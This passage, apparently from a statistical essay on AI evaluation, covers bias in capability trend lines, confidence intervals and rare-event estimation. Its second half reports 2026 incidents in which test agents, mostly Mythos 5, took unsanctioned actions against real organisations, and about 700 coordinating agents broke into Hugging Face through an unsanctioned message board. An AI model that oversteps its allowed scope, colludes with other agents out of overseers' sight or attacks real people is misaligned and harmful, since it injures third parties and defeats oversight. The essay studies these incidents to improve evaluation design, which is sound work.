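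Errors in human times can change the slope of the trend line in the same way. Kwa argues that they hardly matter for the long-run trend, because the tasks span a factor of about 10,000 in length. His colleague Tom Cunningham pointed out that most of the longer tasks have no measured human times, so a systematic error there could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025. Both can be right, because the same error has a larger proportional effect on a shorter trend. Suppose the error grows steadily from nothing for the first system in each trend to a factor of two for the last. Correcting it would lengthen the long-run doubling time from 197 to about 213 days (8%), and the doubling time since 2024 from 89 to about 101 days (13%).

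A joint bootstrap preserves these shared errors. For METR's data, it would work like the paired interval for two horizons, except that the analyst would refit every system on each resampled set of task families and then fit the trend. Epoch's later analysis resamples jointly, refitting the trend in 500 bootstrap versions of the whole index, each with a score for every system.

### Shared lineage

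The residuals would remain dependent even with better measurement, because the systems are related. OpenAI made ten of the 13 reasoning models in Epoch's later trend. Some of these are variants more than separate generations, such as o3 and o3-pro, or GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro. A good training recipe or a large new dataset can also keep a developer's models above the trend for several releases.

One remedy is to let deviations from the trend persist from one release to the next. The first-order autoregressive model used for checkpoints can handle irregular release dates if the correlation between two residuals is $\varphi^{|t_i-t_j|}$. Thirteen points provide very little information about $\varphi$, so the analyst should try several values and report how much the slope's interval changes.

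Another is to add effects for developers and families:

$$C_j=a+b\,t_j+d_{k(j)}+f_{g(j)}+e_j$$

Here $d$ is the lead or lag of developer $k$, and $f$ is that of model family $g$. The 13 record-holders come from only three developers, too few to estimate how much developers vary. Treating developers as fixed effects and using all their main releases would work better, though it would estimate how fast a typical developer improves rather than how fast the record rises.

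### Which systems reach the chart

Systems become record-holders by scoring high, so their measurement errors tend to be positive. Suppose five equally capable systems are released in the same quarter, and their scores have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1.5 index points, about what Epoch's intervals imply for recent record-holders. The highest of the five scores will on average be 1.7 points above that system's true capability.

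If this bias stayed constant, it would raise the trend line without changing its slope. But the bias grows with the number of releases, which can change. If ten equally good systems were released per quarter instead of two, the expected top score would rise by about 1.5 points without any progress. That is small compared with 14 points a year, but it could matter when comparing two short periods.

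A trend line fitted only to record-holders also doesn't reflect periods without progress, because they add no data points and so don't affect the slope. No system set a record between June 9, 2026, and September 1, when Epoch took its data. By late August, Epoch AI's fitted line had reached 165, but the best score was still 162.5.

In its April report, Epoch AI repeated the analysis with all the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whether or not they set records. It also tried daily values, including a version that interpolates between records so that a burst of releases doesn't count as faster progress. Its main conclusions held in every version. However, daily values don't add systems, so treating a thousand days as a thousand independent observations would be pseudoreplication.

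None of this corrects for which systems developers release or evaluators test. A developer can hold back a disappointing model or keep a strong one for internal use, so the trend across public models and the trend inside a laboratory are different quantities to estimate. METR cautions that its chart is not a complete record of the most capable systems, and its May 2026 update listed Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 among recent models without a time-horizon estimate. According to Globaia, METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic gave a higher trend on Anthropic's version of the index than the company's system card did, mainly because METR included newer unreleased models.

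### Describing the past and forecasting

Epoch's first analysis of the break stopped in December 2025, so the records of 2026 provide a real test. We refitted its two models to the 17 points it published and extended them:

| Record-holder | Score in Epoch's later data | Forecast, two segments | Forecast, single line |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex, February 5 | 156.2 | 157.7 | 153.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, March 5 | 158.6 | 158.9 | 154.0 |
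| GPT-5.5 Pro, April 23 | 161.7 | 160.9 | 155.5 |
| Claude Fable 5, June 9 | 162.5 | 162.9 | 156.9 |

The two-segment model's forecasts were never wrong by more than 1.5 points, while the single line's were 3 to 6 points too low. (Epoch recalculates the index as new results arrive, but scores for the same system differ only slightly between the two editions.) The accuracy of the two-segment forecasts is much stronger evidence than the fit to the original 17 data points that the faster pace was real and lasted at least until June 2026. It provides little information about when the pace changed, since a line through only the most recent releases would have forecast about as well.

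Epoch AI also published a forecast for later records, with a 90% prediction interval of 166 to 176 for a record-holder released on January 1, 2027. The calculation combines uncertainty about the scores with the scatter of past record-holders around the line. It assumes exchangeability, meaning that future releases will scatter around the same line in the same way.

Describing the past doesn't require that assumption, because the releases from 2021 to 2025 are a fixed set and the statement that their record rose faster after early 2024 is only about those systems. A forecast also depends on how often the pace changes, and the index shows at most one clear change in four years. Even if changes occur independently at a constant rate, one in four years is compatible with anything from a 0.6% to a 75% chance of another in the next year.

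## Many instances of one system: agent test runs and the July 2026 Hugging Face incident

A system counts once on a trend line, but its developer may run thousands of copies of it at the same time. Whether a thousand of these deployment instances can reasonably be treated as a sample of a thousand depends on what they share and whether they can affect one another.

### Nineteen actions in ten runs

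In July 2026, some agents in a cybersecurity test at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) took unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the Institute found 19 such actions in 10 of its 122 runs, which tested seven systems on two simulated networks.

The run is a better unit of analysis than the action. An agent that takes one unsanctioned action is likely to take more, and the number counted depends on how finely reviewers divide up its behaviour. AISI says that the 19 cases were not separate incidents and came mainly from one agent's sustained activity. Of the 122 runs, 10 (8.2%) included at least one unsanctioned action. Dividing 19 by 122 gives 0.16 actions per run, which is easy to misread as a 16% chance of misbehaviour.

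The 95% Wilson interval for this share runs from 4.5% to 14.4%. It contains every true rate $p$ that satisfies

$$|\hat p-p|\leq1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where $\hat p$ is the observed share. The more familiar interval puts $\hat p$ instead of $p$ under the square root, which works badly for rare events. For one event in 35 runs, it would extend from −2.7% to 8.4%.

AISI gives the number of runs for two of the systems, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that nine of the ten runs involved its Mythos 5 model:

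| System | Runs | Actions | Runs with actions | Share of runs (95% Wilson interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 17 | 9 | 20.9% (11.4–35.2%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 2 | 1 | 2.9% (0.5–14.5%) |
| Five other systems | 44 | 0 | 0 | 0% (0–8.0%) |
| All | 122 | 19 | 10 | 8.2% (4.5–14.4%) |

The actions also cluster within a single system. Mythos 5's 17 actions occurred in nine of its 43 runs. If they had fallen independently across the runs, they would have affected about 14 on average.

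### Comparing the seven systems

If the runs were independent, Fisher's exact test would give a p-value of about 0.02 for the difference between Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. But one agent left accounts and other material on the public internet, and later agents found and used them. If two of the nine Mythos 5 runs went wrong only for that reason, leaving them out would raise the p-value to about 0.06.

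The difference between Mythos 5 and the other six systems together is much more robust. Its p-value is about 0.0003, and it stays below 0.05 even without five of the nine runs. Mythos 5 therefore probably did behave differently from the rest in this test. The cause is less certain, because in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could solve the task only by going outside the permitted scope. If Mythos 5 received that prompt more often than the others, part of the difference belongs to the prompt. (AISI says that some agents also misbehaved when they had everything they needed.)

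The test also had only two scenarios. Generalizing to new scenarios from the variation between these two would leave one degree of freedom, so the 95% interval would extend 12.7 standard errors either way. The zero for the other five systems is weak evidence too. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports simulated replications of the original test that found similar problems in models from several providers, though Mythos 5's were particularly prominent.

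### 700 of 1,200 agents

Also in July, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board. About 700 of them took part in the attack.

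A binomial calculation gives a participation rate of 58.3%, with a 95% interval from 55.5% to 61.1%. This interval is right for few claims, if any. A claim about these 1,200 agents has almost no sampling error, because METR had transcripts from nearly all of them. The remaining errors are in classification. METR delegated much of that work to AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable, and more transcripts wouldn't make their classifications more accurate.

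If the claim concerns the next deployment, the sample is far smaller than 1,200. With an intraclass correlation of only 0.1, the design effect would be about 121 and the effective sample size

$$\frac{1{,}200}{1+1{,}199\times0.1}\approx10$$

The interval would then run from roughly 28% to 89%. Even this is optimistic, because the 0.1 is an assumption and can't be estimated from one deployment, just as the variance between seeds can't be estimated from a single training run.

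The choice of denominator matters more than either interval. The 700 agents were at most a few percent of the tens of thousands OpenAI had launched, but 58% of those that ever used the board. Among the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined in. An agent's chance of taking part depended heavily on its contact with the others, so there is no single rate per agent to estimate.

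A binomial interval does suit one of METR's other results. METR picked 30 transcripts at random from the agents in this incident and found that nine of those agents had received assignments traceable to a single coordinating agent. Because the sample was random, the Wilson interval of 17% to 48% is valid for the agents in this incident. It also gives some idea of how far the agents were from acting independently.

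### Isolated runs, common causes and interference

Agents can resemble each other for several reasons, and a simple statistical model helps to separate them. Let $y_{dk}$ be 1 if instance $k$ in deployment $d$ misbehaves, and let

$$\mathrm{logit}\,P(y_{dk}=1)=\mu+b_{i(k)}+u_d+\gamma s_{dk}$$

Here $b_{i(k)}$ is the effect of instance $k$'s task, $u_d$ is the effect of everything the instances in deployment $d$ have in common, and $s_{dk}$ is the proportion of other instances that instance $k$ has already seen misbehave. The coefficient $\gamma$ measures how strongly an instance responds to that misbehavior.

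In earlier cases, such as GPT-3.5's reviews, the runs were isolated, so $\gamma$ was zero. Runs on the same item resembled each other because they shared $b_i$.

A common cause enters through $u_d$. About 95% of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on one internal research model, and nearly all the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents had the same kind of task and used the same infrastructure, and those that looked for ways to cheat had usually been given a task they couldn't complete by the permitted route. The AISI runs also had common causes. OpenAI notes that the prompt listed the networks in scope but gave no explicit instructions on how the agents could use the open internet.

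As with repeated runs on one item, isolated runs with the same weights, prompt and environment are independent for a claim about that combination, but together they count as a single observation for a claim about other prompts or environments.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a scan of roughly 481 million transcripts from the company's own records found four cases of unauthorized access to real systems, or one in 120 million, and no other incidents of similar severity. An earlier search covered about 141,000 transcripts from cybersecurity tests in which Claude might have had internet access. Those transcripts contained three of the four cases, or one in 47,000, a rate about 2,500 times higher. All four cases occurred in evaluations that were built by the same partner and connected to the internet by a misconfiguration. The chance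 of another case depends mostly on how often such mistakes happen, and the 481 million transcripts contain very few independent examples of them.

Interference means one unit's behaviour changes another's outcome, so $\gamma$ is no longer zero. A chance decision by one agent becomes part of the input to the next, so their outcomes are dependent even when the weights, prompt and environment are fixed. The rate per agent depends on how many agents are running and which agents can reach which others.

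Suppose each agent has a 0.1% chance of starting an attack by itself, and that once one has started, each of the others has a 58% chance of joining. In 1,200 isolated runs, we would expect 1.2 attacks. With 1,200 connected agents, there is a 30% chance that none attack and a 70% chance that about 700 take part. The average rate per agent is about 41%, about 400 times the isolated rate. The intraclass correlation is about 0.3, so the 1,200 agents provide about as much information about that average as three or four independent ones.

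A high participation rate in one deployment could come from a large $u_d$, a large $\gamma$ or both. The final count can't separate them, but the timing helps. Participation among agents on the board rose from about 20% to over 90% on the day one agent announced a breakthrough. Shared weights and tasks alone would give so many agents little reason to change course together. METR also found that agents joined partly out of a general inclination to help their peers. Shared weights probably strengthened this effect, since a message that persuades one copy is likely to persuade the others.

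Communication started more than once. The agent that created the main board didn't know that others had been using a smaller one for about five hours. This suggests that a board was likely to appear eventually in this set-up, and that the outcome didn't depend on one unusual agent. Both boards arose under the same conditions, so they aren't evidence about other set-ups. Several researchers also told METR that these models had been improvising such boards since at least May. Estimating a rate from those reports would require the number of batches of agents in which no board appeared.

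### Zero events and the rule of three

Evaluators of dangerous behaviour often see no cases at all, as with the five other systems in the AISI test. Zero events in $n$ independent runs don't imply a rate of zero. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

This approximation is called the rule of three. The 3 is $-\ln0.05$, or 2.996, rounded up. The limit is about 7% for 44 runs and 1% for 300.

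Clustering breaks the rule. Suppose the 300 runs consist of 30 in each of ten scenarios, and that only some scenarios can trigger the behaviour. If a share $\pi$ of scenarios can, and each run in them has a probability $r$ of showing it, then

$$P(\text{no events})=\Big[1-\pi\big(1-(1-r)^{30}\big)\Big]^{10}$$

Setting this to 5% gives the upper limits:

| Chance per run in a triggering scenario | Upper limit, share of scenarios | Upper limit, average rate per run |
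|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 1.0% |
| 20% | 26% | 5.2% |
| 100% | 26% | 26% |

The rule of three is right in the top row, where nearly every scenario may carry the same small risk. In the bottom row, the 30 runs in a scenario all have the same outcome, so the evaluators have in effect made ten observations. They can't tell from a clean result which row applies.

The limit is even less useful when agents can affect one another. Three hundred clean runs of isolated agents are compatible with a 1% chance that an agent starts an incident on its own. At that rate, at least one agent in a deployment of 1,200 connected agents would almost certainly start one. If the evaluators instead test 300 agents in one shared environment and see no incident, they have observed only one clean deployment. With $n=1$, the exact formula gives an upper limit of 95% for the share of deployments that have an incident.

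### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

Under the rule of three, it takes three million clean tests to bring the limit down to one in a million, even with independent runs. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to assess such rare behaviours with fewer queries by estimating each query's elicitation probability, the chance that a response to it shows the behaviour. A query that produces a refusal may still have a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing something harmful. Repeated runs, which added little to estimates of average accuracy, are useful here because they can reveal such small probabilities.

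The forecast concerns the upper tail. Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that only one query in $n$ exceeds, which is roughly the highest value to expect among $n$ queries. Jones and colleagues convert each probability $p$ into a score, $\psi=-\ln(-\ln p)$, and assume that the highest scores behave like the tail of a Gumbel distribution, one of three limiting shapes for the maximum of many independent values. In that tail, the logarithm of the share of queries above a score falls in a straight line:

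$$\ln P(\psi_i>\psi)\approx a\psi+b$$

They fit $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest scores in the evaluation and extend the line to larger deployments.

For example, suppose the fitted line puts the top one in 100 queries at an elicitation probability of 0.1% and the top one in 1,000 at 1%. The values of $-\ln p$ are 6.9 and 4.6, so each tenfold increase in queries divides $-\ln p$ by 1.5. The line then gives 4.6% for the top one in 10,000 and 13% for the top one in 100,000, although no query in the evaluation had a probability close to that.

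The riskiest query isn't always the main concern. Jones and colleagues also forecast the aggregate risk, the chance of at least one bad response when each of $n$ queries runs once:

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

If every query had an elicitation probability of only one in 100,000, the aggregate risk over 500,000 queries would be 99.3%.

The researchers tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, with 100,000 generated queries for each of 19 substances. They used evaluations of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. Forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 for a method that fitted a log-normal distribution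 to all the data. For the average error to be that large, the 28% of forecasts that missed by more than a factor of ten must have been wrong by well over a factor of 100 on average.

The direction of the errors was more reassuring, because the tail method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the log-normal method. Underestimating the risk is the worse error for a developer deciding whether to release a model.

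Most of these tests used the probability of one specific harmful output, which the researchers could calculate without sampling. In a smaller test with repeated sampling, which is closer to real use, their predictions of whether any query would exceed an elicitation probability of 50% were correct 75% of the time. They also tested 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that adapt a model to a job, on multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power. The average error over all questions was 5 percentage points. On questions where no prompt in the evaluation had made the misaligned answer the more likely one, it was 14 points, compared with 18 for the log-normal method.

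The method assumes that deployment queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. This would not hold if users adapted their requests to the model's answers or if the model were used for a new application. The method also assumes that ten values are enough to estimate the slope of the tail, and its forecasts have no uncertainty intervals. Deployments in the experiments were at most a thousand times the size of the evaluation, so a forecast for billions of queries relies on the line staying straight well beyond the tested range.

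Applying the method to agents would be harder. Measuring a one-in-a-thousand probability takes thousands of attempts at the same task, and an agent run can last for days. The product in the formula for aggregate risk also treats responses as independent once the queries are fixed, so the formula could estimate the chance that one of many isolated agents starts an attack, but not how many others would join.

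### Estimating a rate per deployment

To isolate agents, evaluators need environments that are separate in practice. Giving each agent its own virtual machine isn't enough if agents can leave things for each other on the internet, as happened at AISI, or on shared infrastructure, as at OpenAI. Evaluators could use a simulated internet and reset it after each run, as long as agents behave as they would on the real one. This is uncertain because Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 frequently reasoned that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people.

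To generalize beyond one set-up, evaluators should vary the scenarios and run each a few times. With a budget of 120 runs, 40 scenarios with three runs each would provide much more information about new scenarios than two with 60 each. Evaluators could also assign suspected causes at random. For example, the July incidents suggest but do not show that impossible tasks contribute to misbehaviour. To estimate how much they contribute, evaluators could randomly give half the agents a solvable task and half an impossible one, in separate environments, and compare how often each group misbehaves.

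When agents can communicate, evaluators have to treat the whole deployment as the unit of analysis. They could divide 1,200 agents into 20 unconnected groups of 60 and record whether each group has an outbreak and how far it spreads. In the earlier example, with a 0.1% chance that an agent starts an attack, each group would have about a 6% chance of an outbreak. The expected number of outbreaks is still about 1.2, but the evaluators have 20 outcomes instead of one. They could also open the communication channel in a random half of the groups and compare the halves to estimate the effect of interference.

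Small groups may not predict what happens in large ones, because the chance that an outbreak starts rises with the number of agents, and some forms of coordination may appear only among hundreds of agents. Evaluators would therefore need to test groups of several sizes, including a few close to the size of the planned deployment. The estimates would still be imprecise. One outbreak in ten deployments gives a 95% interval from about 2% to 40%, and it takes 59 deployments without an outbreak to bring the upper limit below 5%.
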